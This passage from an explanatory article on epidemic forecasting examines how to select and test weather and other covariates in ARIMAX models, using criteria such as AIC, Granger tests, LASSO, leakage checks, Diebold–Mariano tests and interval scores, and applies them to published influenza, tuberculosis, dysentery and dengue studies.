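where L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the training data are under the fitted model, k is the number of estimated parameters, n is the number of observations, and log is the natural logarithm. With 120 months of data, each parameter costs 2 points under the AIC and 4.8 under the BIC. A covariate therefore has to be about 1.4 standard errors from zero to lower the AIC and 2.2 to lower the BIC. If an analyst tried 40 useless covariates one at a time, about six would lower the AIC and one would lower the BIC.

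For short series, many forecasters use the AICc, which adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC for a model with k parameters and n observations. With 40 observations, adding an eighth parameter raises the penalty by 3.1 points, compared with 2 under the AIC. Models within 2 points of each other are roughly equal, according to lecture notes from NTNU, a Norwegian university.

With enough data, the BIC will select the true model if it is among the candidates. The textbook chapter *5.5 Selecting predictors* nevertheless favors the AIC and AICc for forecasting, because a true model rarely exists and might not forecast best even if it did. This argument is weaker when an analyst searches dozens of lags, since the AIC's penalty does not account for the search.

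AICc scores are comparable only between models fitted to the same observations with the same transformation and differencing. Adding lags can change which observations are fitted, because a covariate lagged by ten months has no values for the first ten months unless earlier records are available. OTexts' *9.6 Lagged predictors* therefore uses only the last 37 of 40 months to compare models of insurance quotes with zero to three lags of advertising. The model with advertising in the current and previous month had the lowest AICc, 60.0. Refitting it to all 40 months raised the AICc to 65.4, but only because there were more data.

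In their Chongqing study, Zhang and colleagues probably made the mistake of comparing AICs from models fitted to different numbers of months. The model without covariates had an AIC of 1,469. Adding wind speed at a lag of seven months lowered it by 100 points, temperature or humidity at nine months by about 125, and precipitation at ten months by 140. Each drop is about 14 points per month of lag. The training data had 107 months after differencing, and each month contributed about 14 points to the AIC, so losing the first seven, nine or ten months would explain nearly all of the drops. The precipitation coefficient was about two standard errors from zero, so adding precipitation should have lowered the AIC by only about 2 points. Zhang and colleagues chose precipitation because its model had the lowest AIC, and it reduced the RMSE in the test year by 4%.

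### Granger tests, stepwise search and the LASSO

A Granger causality test asks whether a covariate's past improves predictions that already use the disease's own past. The analyst fits one regression on past cases and another that adds, for example, four lags of the covariate. An F-test then compares their sums of squared errors:

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/m] / [S₁/(n − k)]

S₀ is the sum without the covariate, S₁ is the sum with it, m is the number of added lags, and k is the number of coefficients in the larger model. For example, if S₀ = 40,000 and S₁ = 37,000, with 100 weeks of data, m = 4 and k = 9, then F = 1.84. This is below the 5% threshold of about 2.5, so the covariate fails the test.

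A Granger causality test can assess four lags of a covariate together, so ten covariates require ten tests instead of 40. At the 5% significance level, this reduces the chance of at least one false positive from 87% to 40% if the tests are independent and none of the covariates improves the forecast. The test assumes that the series are stationary, the effect is linear, and the model includes enough of the disease's own history. If the model lacks seasonal terms, a covariate can appear predictive only because it follows the same seasonal cycle as the disease. Despite the test's name, a significant result does not establish that the covariate causes the disease. For example, searches for fever remedies may predict influenza reports, but they do not cause infections.

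Stepwise search changes a model one covariate at a time. Forward search adds whichever covariate improves the score most, and backward search starts with all of them and removes the least useful. This is much faster than testing every combination, since forty candidate terms allow about a trillion, but the University of New Mexico's *Introduction to Time Series Analysis* warns that it may miss the best one. The Shaanxi study used forward search, keeping a covariate if it lowered the AIC and had a p-value below 0.05. However, the usual p-values assume that the analyst chose the model before seeing the data, and stepwise search uses the data to choose it.

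freerangestats.info's *Simulations to explore excessive lagged X variables in time series modelling* (2017) shows how badly this can go. The author simulated three unrelated series with 110 observations each, and tried to predict one from 20 lags of all three plus the current values of the other two. Backward search kept eight terms from the unrelated series, all of them with p-values below 0.05, and the adjusted R² was 0.72. An analyst might have concluded that one series affected another after 17 periods.

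The LASSO, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, considers all the covariates at once. It chooses the coefficients βⱼ that minimize

(1/2n) Σ(yₜ − Σβⱼxⱼₜ)² + λΣ|βⱼ|

The LASSO minimizes the sum of two terms, one that measures the model's error and one that penalizes the absolute size of every coefficient. The analyst first puts the covariates on a common scale, since otherwise the penalty would depend on whether rainfall is in millimeters or inches. If the covariates are also uncorrelated, the LASSO moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ, the strength of the penalty, and stops at zero. With λ at 0.1, coefficients of 0.30, −0.15 and 0.08 become 0.20, −0.05 and 0, so the third covariate drops out of the model. In a simulation on freerangestats.info, the LASSO set nearly all the coefficients of the unrelated series to zero.

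The LASSO works best when only a few covariates matter and they are not strongly correlated. Persistence can make even unrelated covariates strongly correlated in a sample, for the same reason that it produces false cross-correlations. Tonini and colleagues simulated 20 independent series, ten of which affected the outcome. As they made the series more persistent, the LASSO selected more of the ten irrelevant ones, while the number of relevant ones it selected hardly changed. They propose prewhitening each covariate and adding past values of the outcome as candidates. In their simulations and a test on euro area inflation, this gave smaller models and better forecasts than the other LASSO methods they tried.

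### Covariates that duplicate each other

Average, minimum and maximum temperature rise and fall together, so a regression has little information with which to separate their effects. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures this overlap:

VIF = 1/(1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of one covariate's variance that the other covariates explain. If minimum and maximum temperature have a correlation of 0.95, R² is about 0.90 and the VIF is about 10. The standard error of each coefficient is then about 3.2 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. Both coefficients may look insignificant even if temperature clearly matters.

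The Shaanxi study started with 14 candidate covariates and removed overlapping ones until every variance inflation factor (VIF) was below 5. Within each group of overlapping covariates, it kept the one with the highest cross-correlation. This assumes that the discarded covariates add no useful information, and the choice among near-duplicates may depend on chance.

Correlation between covariates is less of a problem for forecasting than for explanation. A model might give minimum temperature a coefficient of 12 and maximum temperature one of −9, neither of which makes sense alone, and still forecast well because the errors in the two coefficients largely cancel. The forecasts go wrong when the covariates stop moving together, such as during a spell of hot days and unusually cold nights.

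### Choosing by forecast error

Analysts can also choose covariates by how well they forecast within the training period. In the mumps study, an analyst could forecast each month of 2014 and 2015 one month ahead, refitting each candidate model before each forecast, and choose the candidate with the lowest average error over the 24 months. Testing eight variables at 13 lags this way would take about 2,500 model fits per region.

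This method makes fewer assumptions about the errors than the AIC, and the analyst can use it to compare models at the forecast horizon that matters. But it assumes that the validation years resemble the future, and with only 24 errors, luck can decide between similar models. The chosen model's average error also understates the error to expect in future forecasts, because the analyst chose the model for its low error.

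### Keeping the test data out of the choice

Every step in building the model should use only the training data, including the seasonal adjustment, the prewhitening filter, the cross-correlations and the choice of lag. Estimating the coefficients on the training data isn't enough if the analyst chose the covariates using the whole series.

Using the test data to choose a covariate can make a useless one appear to improve forecasts. Suppose an analyst has 100 training weeks, 20 test weeks and 40 covariates that are pure noise, and adds the one most strongly correlated with the disease model's errors. If the analyst chooses it using only the training weeks, its correlation is typically about 0.24 in those weeks but averages zero in the test weeks, and adding it raises the mean squared test error by about 6% on average. If the analyst chooses it using all 120 weeks, the correlation is about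 0.22, and this chance relation tends to extend into the test weeks. Adding the covariate then appears to lower the test error by about 3%, even though the analyst estimates its coefficient from the training weeks alone, but this gain would disappear in real forecasts.

The Jiangxi study avoided this problem by screening its covariates on data from 2022 and 2023 and keeping 2024 for the test. In *Impact of meteorological factors on the incidence of bacillary dysentery in Beijing*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2017) kept the test years out of the early steps but used them for the final choice. Of the models they built on data from 1970 to 2004, the one with the lowest AIC included rainfall 12 months earlier and temperature two and seven months earlier. On data from 2005 to 2012, its mean squared error was 7.6% lower than that of the model without weather. Without the two-month temperature lag,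 the reduction was 12%, and Yan and colleagues presented that model as the best. The 7.6% is the fairer estimate of the improvement, because choosing that model required only the data up to 2004.

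## How can one tell whether a covariate improves the forecast?

The most direct way is to build one model with the covariate and one without, use both to forecast the same weeks of data that neither was built on, and compare the errors. A better fit to the training data is a poor substitute for this test. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving influenza prediction in Quanzhou, China*, report both fit and forecast accuracy for eight models, and the models that fit best did not forecast best.

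### Eight models of influenza in Quanzhou

Pan and colleagues forecast the weekly percentage of outpatient and emergency visits that were for influenza-like illness. This percentage averaged 2.32%. They trained their models on data from 2016 to 2023 and tested them on data from 2024. The baseline was a seasonal ARIMA(1,1,1)(1,1,1)₅₂ without covariates.

The study kept three of eight weather variables: weekly average barometric pressure (WABP) in hectopascals, weekly average precipitation (WAP) in millimeters, and weekly average wind speed (WAWS) in meters per second. Temperature was left out because it was strongly correlated with pressure. Based on cross-correlations in the training data, the study used pressure and wind from the same week and precipitation from two weeks earlier. The errors in the table are in percentage points.

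| Covariates added | AIC | BIC | RMSE, 2024 | MAE, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 747.86 | 767.33 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Pressure | 737.60 | 760.93 | 1.06 | 0.83 |
| Precipitation | 739.35 | 762.68 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Wind | 743.37 | 766.70 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Pressure, precipitation | 735.45 | 762.67 | 1.04 | 0.82 |
| Pressure, wind | 737.97 | 765.20 | 1.07 | 0.83 |
| Precipitation, wind | 739.61 | 766.83 | 1.01 | 0.79 |
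| All three | 735.94 | 767.05 | 1.05 | 0.82 |

All seven models with covariates have a lower AIC and BIC than the baseline, but only two have a lower RMSE in 2024. The model with pressure and precipitation has the lowest AIC, and the model with pressure alone has the lowest BIC. Both forecast worse than the baseline, as do the other models that include pressure. The model with precipitation alone forecasts best, with an RMSE 2.9% and an MAE 1.3% below the baseline's.

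Part of the improvement in fit comes from missing data. The BIC minus the AIC equals k(log n − 2), where k is the number of parameters and n the number of weeks, so one can calculate from the table that the baseline used 363 weeks and the other models 361, probably because the two-week lag left two weeks without a precipitation value. Each week adds about 2 points to the AIC, so about 4 points of every drop come from the two missing weeks. That leaves a drop of about 6 points for pressure, 4 for precipitation and almost none for wind.

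### What one test year can show

The 2.9% reduction in RMSE amounts to 0.03 percentage points, or 3 visits in 10,000. Because the published errors have only two decimals, the RMSE reduction could be between 2% and 4%, and the MAE reduction could be close to zero.

Pan and colleagues conclude that precipitation significantly improved the forecasts, but they report no test of the difference. Suppose that none of the three covariates had any value, and that each was as likely to lower the error in a given year as to raise it, independently of the others. At least one would then lower the error in seven years out of eight. In 2024 one lowered the RMSE, one raised it and one left it unchanged. The four combinations add little evidence because they use the same three covariates.

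If precipitation is chosen because of its result in 2024, that year is also no longer an independent test of it. Pan and colleagues chose the lags from the training data alone, but appear to have chosen the three variables using correlations over all nine years, including the test year.

Even a fair comparison can mislead if it covers only one season. Reich, McGowan and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts*, compared 21 models of US influenza over seven seasons. Ten of them each had at least one season in which they were more accurate than the model that performed best overall. An analyst with results from only one such season would have preferred a model that was less accurate overall.

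### Changing only the covariate

Pan and colleagues kept the same ARIMA orders in all eight models. If an analyst searches for new orders after adding a covariate, the difference in error reflects both the covariate and the new orders.

McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) give a good example of a fair comparison in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* They forecast case rates in 306 US hospital regions with an autoregression on the current rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. They then added each indicator separately at the same three lags and changed nothing else. Three indicators came from medical insurance claims, one from a symptom survey and one from Google searches. Four of the five improved the forecasts modestly, and one made little difference.

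Extra terms might improve a forecast merely by stabilizing the other coefficients. To check this, McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history and repeated the analysis. The improvement essentially disappeared, so it had come from the information in the indicators. An ARIMAX study could run the same check with little extra work.

### A baseline with seasonality

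If the baseline has no seasonal terms, any covariate with an annual cycle can improve on it. In Quanzhou, for example, the overall correlation between atmospheric pressure and influenza-like illness was 0.22, as one would expect if both are high in winter. But in a separate regression that allowed for season and trend, Pan and colleagues found that high pressure went with less illness. Adding pressure to a forecasting model without seasonal terms might therefore improve it simply because pressure indicates winter, which the date indicates just as well.

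A simple seasonal forecast can also be hard to improve on. *EpiGIS pro* (2026) compared the automated forecasting program Prophet with a rule that repeats the value from a year earlier. For influenza in Australia, Japan and Germany, the rule had a lower RMSE at 4, 8 and 12 weeks ahead. Prophet did better only in the United States.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to improve the forecast. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 preprint, evaluated influenza models against ten baselines, and the share of models that outperformed the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on which one was used. The EPIFORGE 2020 reporting guidelines, published as *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, recommend that researchers justify the comparison they choose.

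An ARIMAX study needs at least two comparisons. Comparing the model with the same seasonal ARIMA without the covariate measures what the covariate adds. Comparing both models with a simple rule, such as repeating last week's or last year's value, shows whether either is worth using.

### Moving the forecast origin

Pan and colleagues describe no updates during 2024, so their models apparently forecast the whole year from its start. If so, the forecast for early January was made one week ahead and the forecast for late December 52 weeks ahead. The average error over the year is then a poor guide to how the models would perform for a health department that updates its forecast every week.

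Rolling-origin evaluation imitates that weekly routine. Starting at the end of 2023, the analyst forecasts the next four weeks, adds the first week of 2024 to the data, refits the model, forecasts again, and so on through the year. This yields 52 forecasts one week ahead and 49 four weeks ahead. Each forecast should use only covariate values available at its origin, which the Quanzhou test did not require.

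The training data can grow with each step or cover a fixed number of recent weeks. A growing window gives more precise coefficients, while a fixed one adapts faster if the relationship changes. McDonald and colleagues refitted their models every day on the latest 21 days, which was feasible because they pooled all 306 regions. A seasonal ARIMA for one city needs several years of data, so it usually has to use a growing window.

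Testing a covariate only one day ahead can miss most of its benefit. *Digital Prescription–Based Influenza Activity Forecasting in Jiangxi Province, China* used a growing window to make daily forecasts 1 to 14 days ahead throughout 2024. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in incidence that the forecasts explained. One day ahead, all the models scored between 0.925 and 0.961, and repeating the latest value scored 0.948. At 14 days, adding online prescriptions for influenza drugs raised the seasonal ARIMA's R² from 0.458 to 0.510 and lowered its RMSE by 5%.

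### Rising, falling and flat periods

Averages over a whole year can also hide when a covariate helps. McDonald and colleagues called a period rising if cases were at least 25% higher than a week earlier, falling if they were more than 20% lower, and flat otherwise. The indicators helped mainly in flat and falling periods. In rising periods, when a warning matters most, only the model with Google searches was more accurate on average than the plain autoregression.

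Analysts should report results by phase together with the overall score, because a model that always predicts a rise will look good if scored only on weeks when cases rose, and forecasters don't know in advance which weeks those will be. They also need to compare models on the same dates, since errors measured in cases are usually smaller when there are few cases.

### Scoring the whole forecast

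A hospital planning beds needs to know how high admissions might go, as well as the most likely number. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecast interval, and it should be about 95% for a 95% interval. In one year of 52 independent weekly outcomes, zero to six misses would be unremarkable, so a measured coverage of 88% or more is compatible with a sound 95% interval.

High coverage alone is not enough, because very wide intervals contain almost everything. In Jiangxi, the 95% intervals of the seasonal ARIMA with prescriptions contained 99.2% of outcomes, so they were probably wider than necessary. The weighted interval score (WIS) takes account of both width and misses. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, start with a score for one interval:

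ISα = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the ends of the interval, and d is how far outside it the outcome fell, or zero if it fell inside. For a 50% interval α is 0.5, and for a 95% interval it is 0.05, so missing the wider interval costs ten times as much per case. The WIS combines K such intervals with the median forecast m and the outcome y:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ(αₖ/2)ISₖ] / (K + ½)

The score is in cases, and lower is better. With no intervals it equals the absolute error.

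In week 8, the invented town had 160 cases, and the model without the search index had forecast 179. Suppose its 50% interval ran from 166 to 192 and its 95% interval from 140 to 218. The outcome fell 6 cases below the 50% interval, so that interval's score is its width plus a penalty, 26 + 4 × 6 = 50. The 95% interval contained the outcome, so its score is its width, 78. The WIS is (½ × 19 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.025 × 78)/2.5, or 9.6.

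| Forecast for week 8 | Median | 50% interval | 95% interval | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without search index | 179 | 166–192 | 140–218 | 9.6 |
| Without search index, narrower intervals | 179 | 175–183 | 167–191 | 13.6 |
| With search index | 164 | 151–177 | 125–203 | 4.2 |

The first two forecasts have the same absolute error, but the second has a higher WIS because both of its intervals are too narrow. A covariate can make intervals too narrow if it improves the fit to the training data by chance, because the model then underestimates its future errors.

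Coverage also tends to be worst when forecasts matter most. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) assessed forecasts of US influenza hospital admissions. In 2022–23, the 95% intervals of the combined forecast contained 86% of outcomes one week ahead and 78% four weeks ahead. During the steep rise in November 2022, one-week coverage fell as low as 29%.

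### Removing covariates one group at a time

When a model has several covariates, an analyst can use an ablation to find what each contributes, by removing one covariate or group, refitting the model and measuring how the forecasts change. In the Quanzhou test year, the model with all three covariates had an RMSE of 1.05. Removing precipitation worsened it to 1.07, while removing wind improved it to 1.04 and removing pressure improved it to 1.01.

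Covariates that duplicate each other, such as minimum and average temperature, should be removed together, because dropping only one may change nothing.

Ablation can also contradict the tests used to select covariates. In the Jiangxi study, prescriptions, online searches and temperature passed a Granger test, but nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant, did not. The researchers included it anyway because earlier studies had linked it to influenza. Using all four covariates made the seasonal ARIMA worse than using prescriptions alone. In a LASSO model, however, the four covariates raised the 14-day R² from 0.487 to 0.551, and removing nitrogen dioxide lowered it to 0.499. Most of the gain therefore depended on the one covariate that had failed the Granger test. The benefit may be real or a coincidence in 2024, and testing this would require another year of data.

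### The Diebold–Mariano test

The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test in 1995 for whether two sets of forecasts differ in accuracy by more than chance would explain. For each forecast date, the analyst subtracts the loss of the model with the covariate from the loss of the model without it. The loss can be the squared error, the absolute error or the WIS. The test statistic is

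DM = √P × d̄/σ̂

where P is the number of forecasts, d̄ is the average difference in loss, and σ̂ is the estimated standard deviation of the differences, adjusted for correlation over time. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

In Quanzhou, adding precipitation to the model lowered the root mean squared error from 1.03 to 1.00, which reduces the mean squared error by about 0.06. If the 52 weekly differences in squared error were independent, this reduction would be statistically significant only if their standard deviation were below about 0.22. The differences are unlikely to be independent when forecasts are made many weeks ahead.

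Forecasts several weeks ahead overlap. One made in week 1 for week 5 and another made in week 2 for week 6 will both be too low if an unexpected outbreak begins in week 3. For good forecasts made h weeks ahead, errors can be correlated up to h − 1 weeks apart. The original test therefore uses

σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)

where γ₀ is the variance of the loss differences and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j weeks apart. Suppose that four weeks ahead, the correlations at one, two and three weeks are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The variance is then four times what it would be for independent differences, and 52 forecasts contain about as much information as 13 independent ones. Ignoring the overlap would double the test statistic.

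Allowing for the overlap is difficult because the analyst must estimate the covariances from the same short series. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, found in simulations that the standard versions of the test report too many significant differences in short samples. A common correction multiplies the statistic by

√[(P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P)/P]

For 52 forecasts made four weeks ahead, the small-sample correction reduces the Diebold-Mariano statistic by only 7%. Shin and Schor applied several versions of the test to 40 quarterly forecasts of US economic growth. Three standard versions found a significant difference, while four that allow more fully for uncertainty about the variance did not. They recommend relying on those four when the results conflict.

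In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) show that as the differences between two forecasts' errors become more strongly correlated over time, the test first loses its ability to detect real differences in accuracy and eventually finds differences that don't exist. Simple baselines are especially likely to cause this correlation. For example, a forecast that repeats last year's season may be too low for two months in a row if this year's epidemic starts early. It can therefore be harder to show an improvement over a poor baseline than over a good one.

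Data from many places don't necessarily solve the problem. If influenza rises in 50 states at once, the forecast errors for those states are related, and Bracher and colleagues note that the test has no widely accepted extension for several places or horizons. McDonald and colleagues made no formal claims of significance for their main results, but checked whether their conclusions held across horizons, phases and ways of averaging the scores. The benefit of the indicators was less clear in forecasts for whole states than in forecasts for hospital regions.

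### Why a significant coefficient is not enough

A covariate's significance in the training data indicates how confident the analyst can be that its effect is not zero. With enough data, even a tiny effect is significant. Adding one coefficient lowers the AIC by about 2 less than the square of its t-statistic, so the corrected drop of 6 points for pressure in Quanzhou puts its coefficient about 2.9 standard errors from zero. That would easily pass the usual significance test, yet pressure made the 2024 forecasts worse.

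Under the approximation in the first section, adding a covariate improves forecasts on average only if its true effect is larger than one standard error of its estimated coefficient. A covariate with a true effect of 0.8 standard errors makes forecasts worse on average, but its estimate will still be statistically significant at the 5% level about one time in eight.

Even a covariate that lowers the AIC may improve forecasts very little. For forecasts one week ahead, dividing the drop in the AIC by the number of training weeks gives a rough estimate of the proportional reduction in mean squared error. Adding pressure lowers the AIC by 6 with 361 training weeks, so the estimated reduction is 1.7% in mean squared error and less than 1% in RMSE.

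One test year is far too short to detect such a gain. Even if pressure has a real effect of this size, chance would move the difference in mean squared error over 52 weeks by about 4% in either direction, and adding pressure would make the one-week forecasts worse in about one year out of three. The analyst would need roughly 20 years of weekly forecasts for the expected Diebold–Mariano statistic to reach 1.96. The 2024 results therefore cannot rule out a small benefit from pressure or establish one from precipitation.

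## Does weather improve the forecasts?

Weather affects the spread of many infectious diseases, but adding it to a model that already uses recent cases and the season has usually changed the forecast error by only a few percent, and has sometimes increased it. In one typical case, adding precipitation improved the influenza forecasts for Quanzhou by 3%, while adding air pressure made them worse. Most of the larger gains come from tests in which researchers chose the covariate by its results in the test period, or may have used weather data that would not have been available at the time of the forecast.

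### How weather acts, and how soon

Temperature, humidity and rain affect how well dengue mosquitoes reproduce and how long they live, and temperature also affects how well they transmit the virus (Johansson, Reich and colleagues, 2016, *Evaluating the performance of infectious disease forecasts*). These effects take time to reach the case counts. Eggs laid in rainwater need one to two weeks to become adults. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the virus needs about two weeks at 25 °C, or one week at 30 °C, before the mosquito can pass it on. The next person infected falls ill about six days later, and the case may take another week to be reported. Rain should therefore raise reported dengue after roughly four to six weeks, or later if the increase takes several rounds of infection to become noticeable.

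The effect of rain also depends on temperature. *Forecasting dengue transmission in Thailand by time and space* (Jafari, 2026), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes an experiment in which researchers bred mosquitoes in heated cages and refilled their water on different schedules. In warm cages, more adults emerged when the water never dried out, but in the coolest cages the schedule made no difference. Strong wind disrupts a mosquito's flight, while moderate wind can carry it further.

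Weather affects influenza cases through fewer steps. The virus survives longer in cold, dry air, and people spend more time together indoors in bad weather. Symptoms start about two days after infection, so weather should affect case counts within a week or two. In monthly data, most of the effect should appear in the same month as the weather.

Tuberculosis also spreads through the air, but the disease can take months or years to develop, so last month's weather can have little effect on this month's cases through new infections. The weather might still affect when people who are already ill see a doctor.

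Bacillary dysentery spreads through contaminated food and water. Warmth helps the bacteria multiply in food, heavy rain can wash sewage into wells, and symptoms usually start within a few days. A Wuhan study cited by Yan and colleagues found about 1% more cases two days after a one-degree rise in temperature. The evidence on rain is less consistent. Studies in Beijing and Taiwan linked it to more dysentery, while studies in Wuhan and sub-Saharan Africa linked it to less.

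These delays determine how far ahead weather data could improve forecasts. If the delay is six weeks, the weather of the past six weeks affects cases that will be reported over the next six, so it could improve forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

### What the season already contains

The temperature in a given month, xₜ, is the sum of the normal value for that time of year, sₜ, and the departure from normal, or anomaly, aₜ. Its effect on cases splits the same way:

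βxₜ = βsₜ + βaₜ

The term βsₜ repeats every year, so a model with seasonal terms already captures it without temperature data. Only βaₜ can add information, and anomalies are usually small. In Fuzhou, a city in southeastern China, the monthly average temperature had a standard deviation of 6.1 °C between 2014 and 2023. If a typical month there is 1 degree from normal, anomalies make up less than 3% of the variance. If each degree adds 5 cases a month, the 20-degree difference between winter and summer adds 100 cases, which the seasonal terms already capture, while a typical anomaly changes the forecast by 5 cases.

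Seasonal differencing removes the normal value, sₜ, from the covariate. The analyst can also subtract sₜ directly, using averages from the training years. If the model has a separate constant for each calendar month, subtracting sₜ does not change the forecasts, because the constants absorb it. Subtracting it matters more when the seasonal terms are only approximate, such as a single sine wave. Raw temperature may then improve the forecast by correcting the shape of the seasonal curve, but adding more sine waves could do the same without weather data.

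Some covariates are defined as anomalies, such as the Standardized Precipitation Evapotranspiration Index (SPEI), a drought index that compares rainfall minus potential evaporation with what is usual for the place and time of year. *Mini presentations teamleaders* (2025), slides from a Brazilian dengue forecasting challenge, includes a model that uses temperature anomalies, drought indices and an El Niño index. El Niño is a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific that changes temperature and rainfall in many countries for months, so it could provide earlier warning than local weather.

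### Influenza in Fuzhou

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the influence of environmental indicators and forecasting influenza incidence*, tested four weather variables and six air pollutants. They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to monthly influenza incidence in Fuzhou from 2014 to 2022 and added each covariate separately, at the lag with the strongest correlation. The test period was January to September 2023.

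All ten covariates lowered the AIC. Zheng and colleagues chose PM10, a measure of airborne particle pollution, at a lag of five months, which had the lowest AIC. Adding it reduced the RMSE in the test period by 3.5%, from 12.48 to 12.03 cases per 100,000 people. For the weather variables temperature and wind speed, the study reports only the fit, so it doesn't show whether they improve the forecasts.

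In the Chongqing mumps study, even the better fit with weather seems to come from missing data. The AIC and BIC values imply that the baseline used 108 months and the temperature models only 105. Dropping three months would lower the AIC by about 10 to 13 points even if temperature had no effect, and the temperature models lowered it by 10. By the same calculation, missing months account for most or all of the 23-point drop for PM10. The coefficient of average temperature was 0.007, so going from the coldest month to the hottest would change incidence by about 0.14 per 100,000, compared with an average incidence of 2.2.

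The test period included the largest epidemic in the data, which peaked in June 2023 at 32.5 cases per 100,000. If the baseline model predicted an ordinary June, that month accounts for about two-thirds of its squared error. Raising the June forecast by 1.6 cases per 100,000 would have improved accuracy as much as adding PM10 did. Because PM10 was lagged by five months, the June forecast depended on the PM10 level from January 2023, so the test apparently used data from after the training period.

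### Tuberculosis in three eastern Chinese cities

Li, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the performance of time series models with or without meteorological factors*, forecast monthly tuberculosis cases in the Jiangsu cities of Xuzhou, Nantong and Wuxi. They trained their models on data from 2005 to 2017 and tested them on data from 2018. They prewhitened six weather variables, then tried combinations of those with significant cross-correlations.

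| City | Covariate in the final model | RMSE without weather | RMSE with weather | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xuzhou | Precipitation two months earlier | 36.2 | 34.0 | −6% |
| Nantong | Air pressure one month earlier | 34.1 | 25.9 | −24% |
| Wuxi | Humidity in the same month | 19.5 | 19.0 | −3% |

These errors are from held-out data, but Li and colleagues used the 2018 results to help choose the final models. In Xuzhou, all 15 models with weather had a lower BIC than the model without it, yet 14 of them had a higher percentage error in 2018. Choosing by BIC alone would have selected the model that used humidity from one month earlier, which had an error of 24.1%, compared with 12.5% for the model without weather.

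The models the researchers chose reduced the average error across the three cities from 12.6% to 10.9%. Choosing by BIC alone would have raised it to 15.3%. They also report that ARIMAX outperformed a recurrent neural network in all three cities, but the comparison favored ARIMAX because they chose the network's settings on a separate set of data.

The result for Nantong is stronger, because the air pressure model also had the lowest BIC there. The model without weather forecast too few cases in each of the first seven months of 2018, by 39 on average. Adding air pressure raised all seven forecasts and halved the shortfall. But both models seem to have forecast the whole year from its start, so the seven low forecasts may all come from a single error in the overall level.

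Forecasts made at the start of 2018 would also have needed weather data from later in the year for 10 of the 12 months in Xuzhou, 11 in Nantong and all 12 in Wuxi. Li and colleagues describe no weather forecasts, so they presumably used the observed values. The associations between weather and tuberculosis also differed between cities. Higher humidity was associated with more tuberculosis a month later in Xuzhou but with less in the same month in Wuxi, while more sunshine was associated with less tuberculosis in Xuzhou and more in Wuxi.

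### Dysentery in Beijing

In the dysentery study, the fit to the training data was a poor guide to how much each covariate changed the mean squared error (MSE) in the test years, 2005 to 2012.

| Covariates added | Change in AIC | Change in test MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall 12 months earlier | −6.8 | −1% |
| Temperature 7 months earlier | −3.0 | −10% |
| Temperature 2 months earlier | −2.2 | +5% |
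| Rainfall 12 and temperature 7 months earlier | −10.9 | −12% |
| All three | −13.8 | −8% |

Rainfall fitted best but barely changed the forecasts. Temperature two months earlier, which has the most plausible lag of the three predictors, made them worse. Nearly all of the gain came from temperature seven months earlier, a lag that is hard to explain for a disease that develops within days. The coefficient at that lag implies about 2% more cases for each additional degree.

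With a seven-month lag, temperatures recorded by the end of 2004 cover only the first seven months of the 96-month forecast. The other 89 months require later temperatures, so the gain appears to depend on weather observed after the forecast begins. Accuracy also declined after the first three years, and Yan and colleagues recommend updating the model with new data.

### Dengue in Mexico

Johansson and colleagues ran a much more demanding test on monthly dengue cases from 1985 to 2012, for Mexico as a whole and for 17 states. Their candidate covariates were average temperature, precipitation and relative humidity. In each month from 1990 to 2007, they refitted the models and forecast cases one to six months ahead, which gave 216 forecasts at each horizon. They kept the data from 2008 to 2012 for a final check. Models with weather covariates forecast no further ahead than the covariate's lag,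 so no forecast required future weather data.

At the national level, forecasting the average case count for each calendar month explained about 24% of the variation in dengue cases. None of the 12 regressions on weather alone did better. The best of them used temperature from four months earlier. That lag may reflect the gap between the warmest months and the dengue season more than any effect of temperature on mosquitoes.

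Adding weather improved a model that used only the previous month's cases, but it made almost no difference one to four months ahead once the model had seasonal terms. A seasonal model with temperature was the best of the 39 models at three months, but models without weather were best at the other five horizons.

The state results show that a covariate can look useful in the data used to choose a model but fail to improve later forecasts. The researchers chose the best short-term model for each state from its results up to 2007, and nine of the 17 models included weather. They then compared these local models with a single seasonal model without weather, ARIMA(1,0,0)(2,1,0)₁₂, applied to every state. In 2008 to 2012, the two approaches were about equally accurate one and two months ahead, but the common model was more than 4% better on average at three to six months. Some of this difference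 comes from the ARIMA terms, since eight of the local models also had no weather. But Michoacán's model with temperature did poorly in the new data, and Jalisco was the only state where weather clearly improved the forecasts in both periods.

Past cases may also contain information about how many people are immune, which weather data cannot show. In every state, the seasonal coefficients were negative, so an unusually large increase in one year lowered the forecast for later years. Johansson and colleagues note that this fits the temporary immunity that follows a large dengue outbreak.

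None of the models was good enough to give early warning of a major epidemic. Both the local and common models underestimated the 2010 epidemic in several places. In forecasts made three months ahead, the 95% intervals for the peak season typically ran from almost no cases to more than Mexico had ever reported.

### Dengue in Thailand

A decade later, Jafari reached a similar conclusion with different methods. The thesis fits Bayesian models to weekly cases in Thai districts from 2013 to 2022. These models combine the data with prior assumptions about the coefficients and share information between neighboring areas. Jafari added covariates to two baselines, an autoregressive model with and without a seasonal component, and made forecasts 1 to 24 weeks ahead as the training data grew.

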